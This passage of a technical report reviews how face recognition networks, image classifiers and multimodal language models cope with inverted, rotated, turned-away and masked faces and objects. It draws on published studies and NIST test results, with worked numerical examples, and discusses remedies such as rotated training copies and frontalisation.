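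The network may have labelled inverted faces as cups only because they resembled none of the upright faces. Its last layer had to choose one of 60 labels, all learned from upright pictures. The responses inside VGG-Face are more informative than the labels. In the first of its last three layers, responses to inverted faces had an average correlation of 0.66 with responses to cups, but close to zero with responses to upright faces. Responses to different people's inverted faces also had a correlation of 0.84 with one another, compared with 0.27 for upright faces. If embeddings behave in the same way, a system that compares two upside-down photographs could make more false matches as well as more false non-matches. Tian and colleagues did not measure match scores at a threshold, so the size of this risk is unknown.

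Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, compared pairs of embeddings from networks trained on different numbers of faces. They trained 1,224 copies of VGG-16 on between 2 and 1,000 people, with 1 to 300 photographs per person. All the training faces were upright and belonged to White adults. The main test was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, using 3,506 pairs, each presented both upright and inverted.

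They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair of images of the same person gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair of images of different people. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and does not depend on a threshold. The table gives the upright AUC minus the inverted AUC.

| Training photographs | Inversion gap, White faces | Inversion gap, Asian faces |
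|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.180 | 0.151 |

The gap widened because training on more upright photographs improved the networks' scores on upright faces but did little for inverted faces, where scores stayed low and levelled off. This fits the earlier finding that networks rarely learn to tolerate changes absent from their training. Networks trained on 10,000 photographs did about equally well whether the photographs showed 50 people or 1,000. These are small training sets by current standards, and the experiment does not show whether the gap keeps growing with millions of photographs.

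Guy and colleagues cite work by Dobs and colleagues in which networks trained on inverted faces recognised inverted faces better than upright ones. They also cite studies by Dobs's and Yovel's groups showing that, in both people and networks, inversion does more harm to telling apart individuals of one kind, such as faces or birds, than to telling one category of object from another. Face recognition consists entirely of telling individuals apart, so an alignment error harms it more than the same rotation would harm a program that sorts chairs from tables.

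### The Thatcher effect and the spacing of features

The psychologist Peter Thompson produced a well-known illusion by turning the eyes and mouth upside down within a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. The altered face looks grotesque when upright but almost normal when the whole picture is upside down.

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, turned the illusion into a measurement that works for any network. They gave the network a normal face and its altered version, first upright and then inverted, and measured the distance between the network's responses to the two faces each time. The Thatcher index is

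(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted).

If the normal and altered faces are 6 units apart when upright and 4 when inverted, the index is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.2. A positive index means that the network, like a person, separates the two faces more when they are upright. Comparing raw pixels gives an index of zero, because turning both pictures upside down doesn't change the differences between them.

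Jacob and colleagues calculated the index for 20 pairs of faces in three networks with nearly the same architecture. In VGG-Face, it rose from layer to layer and stayed high at the end. In VGG-16 trained on objects, it was positive in some middle layers and slightly negative in the last two. A VGG-16 with random weights showed no effect. Tian and colleagues also found, with a different kind of test, that training on upright faces produces the effect and the architecture alone does not.

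People find inverted faces hard to recognise. A common explanation is that they recognise faces partly by the spacing of the features, which they judge poorly when a face is upside down. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, asked whether face networks also use spacing. They edited frontal photographs of 48 women in two ways. In some versions they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down. In others they replaced the eyes or the mouth with another woman's. They measured how far each change moved the embeddings in two networks with quite different designs.

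Changing the spacing between facial features moved the embeddings more than replacing the features did, partly because it altered more of the picture. Strehle and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the raw pixels. Relative to the pixels, the networks magnified the spacing changes and left the effect of replaced features about the same. The experiment shows that face networks use the spacing information that people are thought to lose in inverted faces. But all the faces were upright, so it did not test whether the networks lose this information too.

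The inversion effect is poor evidence that networks recognise faces very differently from people, because people show it too. As children grow up, they improve at recognising upright faces but hardly at all at recognising inverted ones, and the same happened to networks when Guy and colleagues enlarged their training sets. Guy and colleagues do not conclude that experience fully explains the effect in people. Their networks learned from still photographs labelled with names, which is not how infants learn, and people may be born with some preference for upright faces.

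### Small rotations of objects

Object classifiers usually have no alignment step, partly because objects as different as a teapot and a bus share no common landmarks. Any tolerance to rotation must therefore come from the network itself.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how well classifiers tolerate rotations and shifts too small to bother a person. They moved pixels with the same formulas as in alignment, but without the scale. Rotations went up to 30 degrees either way, and shifts up to about a tenth of the picture's width. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each test picture, and counted the picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

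| Test pictures | Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy if any of the 775 versions can fool the network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 (very small photographs) | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

The right-hand column shows the worst case for rotation and shift combined. For most pictures, some small movement makes the network give a wrong label, but this does not mean that the network fails on most rotated pictures. A single randomly chosen movement lowered accuracy by up to 30%, which is still a large drop for such small changes. Some of the loss may come from the black corners that rotation left in the pictures.

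The worst case matters mainly if someone is trying to fool the classifier, and that person would not need to know how the network works. Engstrom and colleagues found that trying a handful of random rotations and shifts was usually enough, whereas the mathematical searches that work well for other attacks often got stuck.

### Asking a model how a picture is turned

A classifier gives only a label, but multimodal language models such as GPT-5 can answer questions about a picture in words, so researchers can ask them directly how the picture is turned. Answering correctly requires equivariance rather than invariance, because the right answer changes with the rotation.

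In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs turned counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked them to choose the angle. Guessing would score 25%. The results below are for a set of 50 photographs that they also tested people on.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
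| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

The models almost always recognised upright pictures and did fairly well on upside-down ones. They did badly on quarter turns, mostly because they mixed up the two directions. When Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only quarter turns and asked for the direction, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 507 of 600 pictures, although half were clockwise. GPT-5 did much better on this simpler question, but it also confused quarter turns with upright and upside-down pictures, so its overall score was no higher. Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results. In one case, GPT-4o wrote as if 90 degrees counter-clockwise and 270 degrees clockwise were different rotations, though they are the same.

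Symmetry may be one reason for the confusion. If the left and right halves of a scene look alike, as they roughly do in a portrait, a quarter turn clockwise gives the left-right mirror image of a quarter turn counterclockwise. Jacob and colleagues found that a network trained on objects responds more similarly to a picture and its left-right mirror image than to a picture and its top-bottom flip, as people and monkeys do. This would make the two quarter turns harder to tell apart than upright and upside-down pictures, but the link is a conjecture that neither group tested.

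Three 2026 papers found related weaknesses. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of one object, the second turned by 15 degrees, and asked for the direction and angle. The model answered correctly only for a turn to the right and got both in-plane rotations wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* asked commercial models which way the letter E faced on an eye chart. They did well when it faced right, as in ordinary text, and most of their errors fell on a single direction. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, models could read a picture after a half turn but could not predict the result from the original.

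*Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) tests separately whether models notice a rotation and whether they can judge its size. Nine open models noticed that an object had turned in 84.2% of cases on average. When they had to judge whether the turn was more or less than 90 degrees, they scored 37.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 93.3% for people. The objects in this test seem to have turned in depth, so the results are less relevant to rotated photographs than RotBench's are.

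Rotation can also change a model's description of an image. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) gives the example of a portrait that Google's Gemma-3 described as a young man when it was upright or tilted by 45 degrees, but as a woman when it was rotated by 90 degrees. In another example, rotation changed the description to a proboscis monkey. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

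Niu and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, may discard the orientation, or the language part of the model may fail to use it. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested the first possibility on four open models in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*. They rotated pictures in steps of one degree and fitted a linear formula to predict the angle from the encoder's numbers. On angles not used in the fitting, the formula was off by less than 3 degrees on average, although the models themselves failed when asked.

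The encoder's output therefore contains the orientation. But Gopinath and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each picture or set of pictures, and tested it at angles only a degree or two from the training angles. They showed that the encoder responds to rotation in a regular way, but not that one rule can be used to recover the orientation of a picture the model has never seen, which is what RotBench requires. They also found the information spread over tens of thousands of numbers, and leave open whether that is why the language part does not use it.

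### Weighing the remedies

Developers can add rotated copies to the training pictures, run the software on the picture in several orientations, or estimate the orientation first and turn the picture upright. Shi and colleagues compared versions of all three for face detection. The table gives the share of faces found at 100 false alarms, averaged over the four orientations, and the speed on an ordinary 2018 processor.

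| Method | Faces found | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on rotated copies | 84.9% | 31 |
| Large network (Faster R-CNN) trained on rotated copies | 86.2% | 0.5 |
| Upright detector run four times | 85.5% | 15 |
| Orientation estimated once, then upright detector | 84.8% | 12 |
| PCN | 87.4% | 29 |

PCN estimates the orientation in stages. Its first network decides only whether a possible face is upright or upside down, and turns it 180 degrees if needed. The second leaves it as it is or turns it 90 degrees either way. The third estimates the remaining angle, which is at most 45 degrees. For example, a face at 130 degrees gets a half turn, which leaves it at −50 degrees, and then a quarter turn, which leaves it at 40 degrees for the last network to estimate. The first two decisions were right 95% and 96% of the time, and the last estimate was off by 8 degrees on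 average, so the face still needs alignment afterwards.

The fairest comparison in the table is between PCN and the small network trained on rotated copies, because Shi and colleagues built both from the same networks. PCN, which estimates the orientation in stages, found 2.5 percentage points more faces at almost the same speed. The two methods that use upright detectors were at a disadvantage because those detectors were smaller than PCN. All the differences are small, and the results come from the designers of the winning method.

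Engstrom and colleagues found that adding randomly rotated and shifted copies to the training data largely solved the problem for classifiers of handwritten digits but helped little with photographs. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 31% to 34%. They got better results by generating ten random versions of each training picture and training on the one the network handled worst. They also had the trained network label several slightly moved versions of a picture and took the most frequent answer. Their best model reached 56%. This training took about six times as long, and the vote requires running the network several times per picture. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared training of this kind with architectures designed for rotation and concluded that the training is enough to improve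 both accuracy and robustness to such changes.

Voting also helps language models. Niu and colleagues rotated each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked GPT-4o for the angle of each version, subtracted the rotation they had added and took the majority answer. If a picture starts at 270 degrees, one of the four versions is upright and another is upside down, and the model usually gets both right. If it answers "90" for the other two, one of those answers is also correct, so the right angle wins by three votes to one. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%. The method needs four answers per picture and assumes that the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees.

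When Niu and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on 1,000 other photographs, its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from near zero to about 80%. But on pictures given a quarter turn, accuracy improved for one direction only when it fell for the other.

Estimating the orientation first makes most sense when the input has a clear upright position and the next step works well on upright input, as with faces and printed pages. *Seeing Straight* (2025) uses a separate module to find a page's orientation, so that an unchanged text recognition program can read the straightened page. A wrong estimate can make an easy case fail by turning an upright face upside down before it reaches the embedding network. A system can guard against this by keeping the original orientation as a second candidate. Microscope slides and photographs taken from directly overhead have no upright position to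 estimate, so rotated training copies or group-equivariant convolution suit them better.

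## Faces turned away from the camera

Alignment can correct for a tilted head but not for a head turned left or right. As the head turns, surfaces that slant away from the camera look narrower (foreshortening), the head hides more of the far side of the face (self-occlusion), and the side of the head comes into view.

### The geometry of a turned head

The position of any point on the head in the picture depends on two measurements. One is x, how far the point lies to the right of the middle of the face as the camera sees it. The other is z, how far it lies in front of the vertical axis around which the head turns. If the camera is far enough away for perspective not to matter, turning the head moves the point to the horizontal position

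x′ = x cos(yaw) + z sin(yaw),

while its height in the picture stays the same. The table applies this formula to a head with invented but plausible measurements in millimetres. "Near" means the side that turns towards the camera.

| Point | x | z | Position at 0° | Position at 45° | Position at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near eye | −30 | 70 | −30 | 28.3 | 70 |
| Far eye | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70.7 | 70 |
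| Nose tip | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70.7 | 100 |
| Near ear | −75 | 0 | −75 | −53.0 | 0 |

From the front, the eyes appear 60 mm apart, with the nose tip midway between them. At 45 degrees, the eyes appear 42 mm apart and the nose tip is directly below the far eye. The distance from the near eye to the near ear appears to grow from 45 mm to 81 mm, because the temple and cheek now face the camera. In profile, the eyes line up, so the near side of the head hides the far eye.

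Small turns also change the apparent proportions of the face. At 15 degrees, the eyes appear only 3% closer together, but the nose tip appears to move 8 mm away from the midpoint between them.

Turning the head brings the eyes closer together in the image, which disrupts alignment. Software that scales each face until the eyes are a standard distance apart will enlarge a face turned 45 degrees by 41%, making it too tall. At 90 degrees the distance between the eyes is zero, so this scaling is impossible.

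Stretching the picture sideways as well does not solve the problem. If a stretch and shift put both eyes back in their frontal positions, every other point is still (z − 70) tan(yaw) millimetres from where it belongs. At 45 degrees, the nose tip is 30 mm to one side and the ear is 70 mm too far out. At 60 degrees, these errors grow to 52 mm and 121 mm. Slanting the picture could bring the nose back, since it is lower than the eyes, but not the ear, which is at about the same height.

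A more elaborate warp could move each point by a different amount, but it would require the depth of each point. The formula gives one number, x′, for two unknowns, x and z. At 45 degrees, x′ is 70.7 for both the far eye and the nose tip, although in the frontal face the eye is 30 mm from the middle and the nose tip is in the middle. At 90 degrees, the cosine is zero and x drops out of the formula, so two people with identical profiles could have eyes set different distances apart. A warp also cannot supply pixels for a surface that the camera did not capture.

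### Early comparisons and the 2017 challenge

People match a frontal photograph to a profile almost as well as they match two frontal photographs. In *Frontal to Profile Face Verification in the Wild*, Sengupta, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested how well people and programs could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. People were right about 96.2% of the frontal pairs and 94.6% of the pairs that combined a frontal photograph with a profile. A deep network that did about as well as people on the frontal pairs was right about only 84.9% of the mixed pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The photographs were of celebrities, so some participants may have already known the faces from several angles. Later networks have come close to a perfect score on this test, so the 10-point gap between people and the network reflects the technology of 2016.

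A US government contest the following year used harder photographs and stricter measures. Grother, Ngan and colleagues (2017), in *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, tested 16 commercial and academic entries for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The verification test used 141,331 press photographs of 3,548 adults. Professional photographers took most of them, so focus and exposure were good, and the main difficulty was yaw and pitch, in some pictures up to full profile. The winner, NTechLab, had an FNMR of 0.22 at an FMR of 0.001, meaning that it rejected 22% of genuine pairs at a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

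Grother and colleagues examined yaw separately, using software to estimate it for every face. They set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of one in 1,000 for faces within 15 degrees of frontal, and used the same threshold at all other angles. The false non-match rate was generally lowest when both faces were frontal, somewhat higher when both were turned by the same angle, and higher still as the difference between the two angles grew. This is consistent with the geometry, because two pictures at the same yaw show the same surfaces of the face.

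Yaw made little difference to the false match rate of many of the more accurate algorithms. Some algorithms produced few false matches between faces at different angles, apparently because they could hardly match anyone when the angle changed. Others wrongly matched different people more often when the angles differed, which Grother and colleagues describe as a security weakness for uses such as unlocking a phone. They caution that the pose estimates behind all these comparisons were imprecise.

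The challenge also included searches with photographs taken at controlled angles, against galleries of 16,000 to 691,282 frontal portraits. Many algorithms did very well with frontal pictures taken on the same day but much worse at 40 degrees of pitch, up or down. Most failed on profiles. With the high threshold that a surveillance system would use, accuracy began to fall at smaller yaw angles, because turning the head lowers the right person's score even while that person still ranks first. Gallery size affected accuracy much less than pitch did.

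By 2019, a few algorithms could identify a person in a side-view photograph by searching a gallery of frontal ones. NIST reported that their accuracy was approaching what the best algorithms achieved in about 2010 when both photographs were frontal. It called tolerance of a 90-degree change "a long-sought milestone in face recognition research". NIST (2020) repeated this finding and, after talking to developers, attributed the general gains in accuracy to deep convolutional networks.

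### NIST's results at 45 degrees and beyond

NIST has published regular results for strongly turned faces since 9 February 2023, when it added a category for them to its verification test. Algorithms in this category compare visa portraits with border-crossing photographs in pairs whose yaw differs by at least 45 degrees. Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST's new high-angle dataset* (2023) reported the leading result that June as a false non-match rate (FNMR) of "0.0025 percent" at a false match rate (FMR) of "0.000001 percent".

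Both numbers are almost certainly fractions that the article mislabelled as percentages. NIST sets the FMR for this category at one in a million, which is 0.000001 as a fraction but 0.0001 as a percentage. Paravision's FNMR was therefore 0.25%, meaning it wrongly rejected 25 of every 10,000 genuine pairs. If the article's units were right, the best algorithm of 2023 would have made about a hundredth as many errors as the best one of 2026, even with a far stricter threshold.

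The most recent results are in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, a developer that takes part in the test. Neurotechnology reviewed NIST's table on 19 October 2026 and calculated the median for each category. The table lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers, some of which may have no result in a given category.

| FNMR at an FMR of one in a million | All visa-border pairs | Yaw difference of 45° or more | Increase |
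|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.14% | 0.24% | 1.7 times |
| Neurotechnology | 0.19% | 0.96% | 5.1 times |
| Median | 0.78% | 3.85% | 4.9 times |

The best algorithm in the yaw category rejects 24 of every 10,000 genuine pairs, and the median algorithm rejects 385, or 16 times as many. For visa-border pairs in general, the median error rate is less than 6 times the best. A buyer who reads only about the leading algorithm will therefore get a misleading idea of how a typical product handles turned heads.

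An algorithm that ranks well on ordinary photographs may still do less well on faces turned away from the camera. Neurotechnology's algorithm comes close to the leader on the general visa-border test but makes four times as many errors as the leader in the yaw category. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that ROC's new algorithm ranked fourth on pairs of mugshots and fifth on pairs of border photographs, but 14th in the yaw category.

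The best result has hardly changed in more than three years, from 0.25% in June 2023 to 0.24% in October 2026. Progress over that period has come mostly from other developers catching up. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk at a NIST conference in April 2025, Klare compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. He claimed that errors had fallen more than threefold for faces turned more than 45 degrees to the side, compared with about 1.5-fold on ordinary visa-border pairs and 1.3-fold on kiosk photographs, while accuracy on mugshots was largely unchanged.

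Klare works for ROC, which sells face recognition, but he took his numbers from NIST's public table. He compared groups of leading algorithms, so his results do not show that typical products improved threefold. The older algorithms also date from before April 2022, when NIST had no yaw category and developers had less reason to work on large angles.

### Searches with full profiles

The yaw category combines all differences from 45 degrees upwards, so its error rates may be a poor guide to full profiles. NIST tests full profiles separately by using side-view mugshots to search a gallery of 1.6 million people. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives the results NIST published on 14 March 2023 for 341 algorithms from 93 developers. The thresholds in the table allow a false alarm in 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery.

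| Share of searches that miss the right person | Frontal mugshots | Profile mugshots |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm, by rank one | 0.08% | 5.17% |
| Neurotechnology, by rank one | 0.10% | 5.81% |
| Best algorithm, with a threshold | 0.10% | 5.89% |
| Neurotechnology, with a threshold | 0.26% | 16.00% |

The best algorithm missed about one profile in 19, roughly 65 times the miss rate for frontal mugshots. ROC's figure of about 95% rank-one accuracy on profiles also comes from Klare's talk. The table confirms that figure but shows that the best algorithm had already reached 94.8% two years before the talk.

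Neurotechnology was close to the best algorithm by rank one, but its miss rate nearly tripled when NIST applied the threshold. In most of the misses at that threshold, its algorithm ranked the right person first, but with a score too low for use without a human reviewer. For the algorithm that did best with a threshold, nearly all the misses were searches in which the right person did not rank first. The results do not explain those misses. The software may have failed to find the face or computed a poor embedding, and a photograph filed under the wrong name would also count as a miss.

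Profile mugshots are fairly easy to recognise compared with other profile images. Police take them in the same session as a frontal mugshot, with the same standardised set-up, so the lighting is good, the resolution is high and little covers the face. A person walking past a security camera may be in profile, poorly lit and far away, and the mugshot results do not measure the combined effect of these problems.

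Kiosk photographs, which show downturned and partly cropped faces, give some idea of what happens when several problems occur together, although yaw in them is mild. In October 2026, Neurotechnology reported that the best FNMR for comparing border photographs with kiosk photographs was 3.34% and the median was 13.17%. Both are much higher than in the yaw category, even though NIST set a more lenient FMR of one in 100,000.

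### Training on more profiles

NIST tests algorithms without access to their inner workings, so its results show how well the leading ones handle turned faces but not how they do it. Researchers have published several methods, and each has to deal with the information missing from an image of a turned face.

The most direct method is to train on more photographs of the same people from different angles, which pushes the network to learn features that all the views share. According to Grother and colleagues, the first deep face networks learned to tolerate changes in pose from many photographs of roughly 10,000 people, and later developers used photographs of around 10 million people.

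Suitable pictures are scarce, and even with plenty of them, some useful features are lost when a face turns away. For example, Strehle and colleagues found that face networks are sensitive to the spacing of the eyes, but in a full profile the horizontal distance between the eyes is zero for everyone. The network must then rely on features such as the outline of the nose and the shape of the ear, and the ear may be barely visible in a frontal photograph.

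The way a system stores and compares photographs can reduce the need for this tolerance. In the 2017 results, faces turned by the same angle matched better than faces at different angles, so a police database that keeps side-view mugshots as well as frontal ones lets a profile search compare similar views. Grother and colleagues also point out that a system designed for one pair of poses can have its own threshold, which prevents a rise in false matches but increases false non-matches. Neither measure helps when the only stored picture is a passport portrait.

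### Mapping profile embeddings to frontal ones

Another method leaves the recognition network unchanged and corrects its output. A small additional network learns from pairs of photographs how a person's embedding changes between profile and frontal views. If p is the embedding of a turned face, the corrected embedding is

p + g · r(p),

where r(p) is the learned correction and g rises from 0 for a frontal face to 1 for a full profile. Frontal photographs therefore keep their original embeddings.

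In the invented example from the start of the report, Anna's profile had the embedding (0.28, 0, 0.96) and her first frontal photograph had (0.8, 0.6, 0). Adding the correction (0.52, 0.6, −0.96) to the profile's embedding gives the frontal photograph's embedding, which raises their similarity from 0.22 to 1. The correction takes little computing time and produces no picture.

But the correction can use only the information that the original network kept. If Bea's profile also had the embedding (0.28, 0, 0.96), the small network would give it the same correction, and it would match Anna perfectly. In practice, two people's profiles rarely produce identical embeddings, but the closer the embeddings are, the harder it is for the small network to separate them. The method also needs an estimate of yaw to set g, so an error in that estimate can correct a frontal face unnecessarily or correct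 a profile too little.

### Fitting a three-dimensional face

Other methods produce a new picture of the face looking straight ahead, a process researchers call frontalisation. The recognition network then receives the kind of picture it handles best.

One way to produce a front view from a photograph of a turned face is to fit a morphable model, a three-dimensional average face that software can reshape. Developers use scans of many heads to build the average and a set of standard variations, such as a wider jaw or a longer nose. Any face in the model is the average plus a weighted sum of these variations. The software adjusts the weights, the head's angle and the lighting until its picture of the model resembles the photograph. It then turns the model to face the camera and draws it again.

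The model supplies the depth that a photograph lacks, on the assumption that the person's head is a combination of the scanned heads. If that assumption is wrong, the error in the frontal picture grows with the yaw of the original photograph. If the model's nose tip is 10 mm too far forward, it will appear 10 mm off centre when the original yaw is 45 degrees and 17 mm off centre when it is 60 degrees. A model with a limited set of variations also cannot reproduce every individual detail that helps to tell similar people apart. The software still has no pixels for the hidden cheek, so it must mirror the visible one or use the model's average skin.

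### Generating a frontal view

A generative network can learn to produce the frontal picture without an explicit model of the head. Many frontalisation systems are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks are trained against each other. One learns to draw a frontal face from a turned one so that it passes for a real photograph, and the other learns to tell the drawn faces from real photographs. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) mentions two well-known examples from 2017. DR-GAN learns a description of the face that is separate from its pose, and TP-GAN combines a view of the whole face with views of its parts.

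This training rewards faces that look real, whether or not they look like the right person. If a woman has a scar on her hidden cheek, the photograph doesn't show it, and a generated face with smooth skin there will look just as real. A full profile also doesn't show the distance between her eyes, so the generator has to fill in a plausible one. Developers can add a penalty when the embedding of the generated face differs from that of a real frontal photograph of the same person. This improves the generator's guesses on average, but they can still be wrong. The result may be a sharp, convincing face with invented details, which a recognition network will use in the same way as real ones.

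### A test of head pose correction

Norman and Farid tested whether such tools help recognition in practice. They used about 491,000 photographs from CASIA-WebFace to build lineups like those a police witness might see. For each source photograph, they chose the five photographs with the most similar embeddings as decoys, then added another photograph of the same person. The network succeeded if it ranked that person's photograph above all the decoys. Guessing would succeed one time in six, but the similar decoys make the task much harder than random strangers would.

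The researchers tested ArcFace and FaceNet, a 2015 research network, with two frontalisation tools. NextFace fits a three-dimensional face model, and CFR-GAN generates a frontal view and tries to remove anything covering the face. In some tests they then applied CodeFormer, which sharpens poor-quality face images by replacing unclear parts with entries from a learned collection of high-quality facial features. They processed all six photographs in each lineup but left the source photograph unchanged.

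| Processing of the lineup photographs | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |

Every treatment lowered accuracy for both networks. NextFace lowered it the most, cutting ArcFace's accuracy by more than half. Norman and Farid found that NextFace sometimes warped the face and left out the neck and shoulders, while CFR-GAN blurred skin texture, making faces look more alike. They conclude that the tools appear to remove or distort the features that distinguish people. Each failure in this test means that a decoy ranked above the right person, so similar errors in a police investigation could direct attention to someone else.

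CodeFormer partly repaired the damage from NextFace. When applied after CFR-GAN, it improved FaceNet's results but made ArcFace's slightly worse, which contradicts the paper's claim that the combination worked better than either tool alone.

The paper's more hopeful result is that CFR-GAN followed by CodeFormer corrected 9,749, or 31.9%, of the 30,535 lineups that ArcFace had failed without any processing. For FaceNet, the share was 42.1%. Many of the original failures had been narrow, so a small change in similarity was enough to put the right person first. However, the same treatment spoiled 21.5% of the lineups that FaceNet had got right. For ArcFace, an overall accuracy of 77.8% implies that the treatment spoiled only about 17%, so the paper's figure of 60% cannot be correct for the full set of lineups.

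Correction would therefore be useful if a system could apply it only to the lineups that were going to fail, but in a real search nobody knows in advance which ones those are. Norman and Farid trained a separate program to predict failure from the photograph's sharpness, lighting, head angle and other features. They designed it to predict failure conservatively. Its failure predictions were right 91.6% of the time, but it detected only 51.8% of all failures.

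The paper reports that ArcFace's accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.8% when this program chose which lineups to correct. Fixing 31.9% of the 10.5% of lineups that failed would add about 3.3 percentage points, but only if the program identified every failure. It misses nearly half of them, so it could not produce this gain if it fixed the same share of the failures it caught.

The paper's detailed results for the prediction program show a much smaller benefit. The program correctly predicted 3,178 failures, and correction turned 221 of them, or 7%, into successes. It also wrongly flagged 292 successful lineups, and correction spoiled 31 of those, leaving a net gain of 190. The counts are consistent with the 48,965 samples that the researchers set aside for the final evaluation, which would mean accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers had removed unnatural body poses, completely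 hidden faces and extreme lighting from this data, so the result may not apply to the most difficult photographs.

The lineups contained faces at all angles, including frontal ones that correction can only make worse, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of yaw. Both recognition networks are research models that were not trained on corrected pictures, so a commercial system designed to work with frontalisation might do better. The photographs were mostly of celebrities, and Norman and Farid warn that blurred, heavily compressed surveillance footage may give different results.

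They advise agencies to record which tool altered a picture, with what settings and when, so that courts and auditors can consider this. They also suggest showing human examiners the predicted risk of failure as a sign that a lineup needs closer scrutiny or more evidence. This does not require altering the photograph.

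## Faces and objects partly hidden

A covering object harms recognition in two ways. It hides features the network would otherwise compare, such as the nose, and it adds its own edges, colours and textures, which the network encodes along with the rest of the image. A head in profile also hides some of its features, but it doesn't add any from another object.

An invented example shows the two effects separately. Suppose a network makes an embedding by adding a contribution from the eye region to one from the lower face. Anna's eyes contribute (3, 0, 0, 0) and her lower face (0, 4, 0, 0), so her uncovered face gives (3, 4, 0, 0). Bea's eyes contribute (0, 0, 3, 0) and her lower face (4, 0, 0, 0). A face mask replaces anyone's lower-face contribution with (0, 0, 0, 4).

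| Comparison | Cosine similarity | Result at a threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna uncovered, Anna with the lower face simply missing | 0.60 | match |
| Anna uncovered, Anna masked | 0.36 | no match (an error) |
| Anna uncovered, Bea uncovered | 0.48 | no match |
| Anna uncovered, Bea masked | 0 | no match |
| Anna masked, Bea masked | 0.64 | match (an error) |

Hiding the lower face reduces Anna's similarity to herself by 0.40, and the mask itself reduces it by another 0.24. When both women wear masks, their matching masks make them look alike. Real networks do not add up regions this simply, but tests of commercial algorithms show the same pattern of errors.

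Covering a face can also spoil alignment. A mask hides the nose tip and the corners of the mouth, so the landmark finder has to estimate their positions. Suppose a face is already in the standard position, with the eyes 40 pixels apart and the mouth 40 pixels below them. If the landmark finder places the mouth 10 pixels too low, the best fit to the eyes and mouth shrinks the face to about 86% of its proper size before it reaches the embedding network.

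### Masks before developers expected them

The Covid-19 pandemic created something close to a natural experiment. NIST already had algorithms from developers who had not expected a test on masked faces, and from mid-March 2020 it received new ones from developers who did.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 of the older algorithms by comparing about 1 million good portraits from immigration applications with 5.2 million webcam pictures from US border crossings. They used software to draw masks on only the webcam pictures, to simulate an officer checking a masked traveller against her visa photograph. For each algorithm, they set the threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000 on unmasked pictures and kept it for the masked ones.

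Drawing the masks let the researchers change one property at a time. The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR) of four algorithms for a light-blue mask as wide as the face, drawn at three heights.

| Developer | No mask | Below the nose | Over the nose | Near the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| VisionLabs | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Dahua | 0.4% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 20.3% |
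| Rank One | 1.3% | 24.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% |

With the highest mask, which covered about 70% of the face, the best algorithm still accepted more than 95% of genuine pairs. The median algorithm did far worse. Its false non-match rate rose about 10-fold with the lowest mask, 25-fold with the middle one and 36-fold with the highest. The most accurate algorithms had error rates of about 5% with the highest mask, while many otherwise competent ones failed on 20 to 50% of masked pictures. NIST conflated these two findings when it announced that even the best of the 89 algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%.

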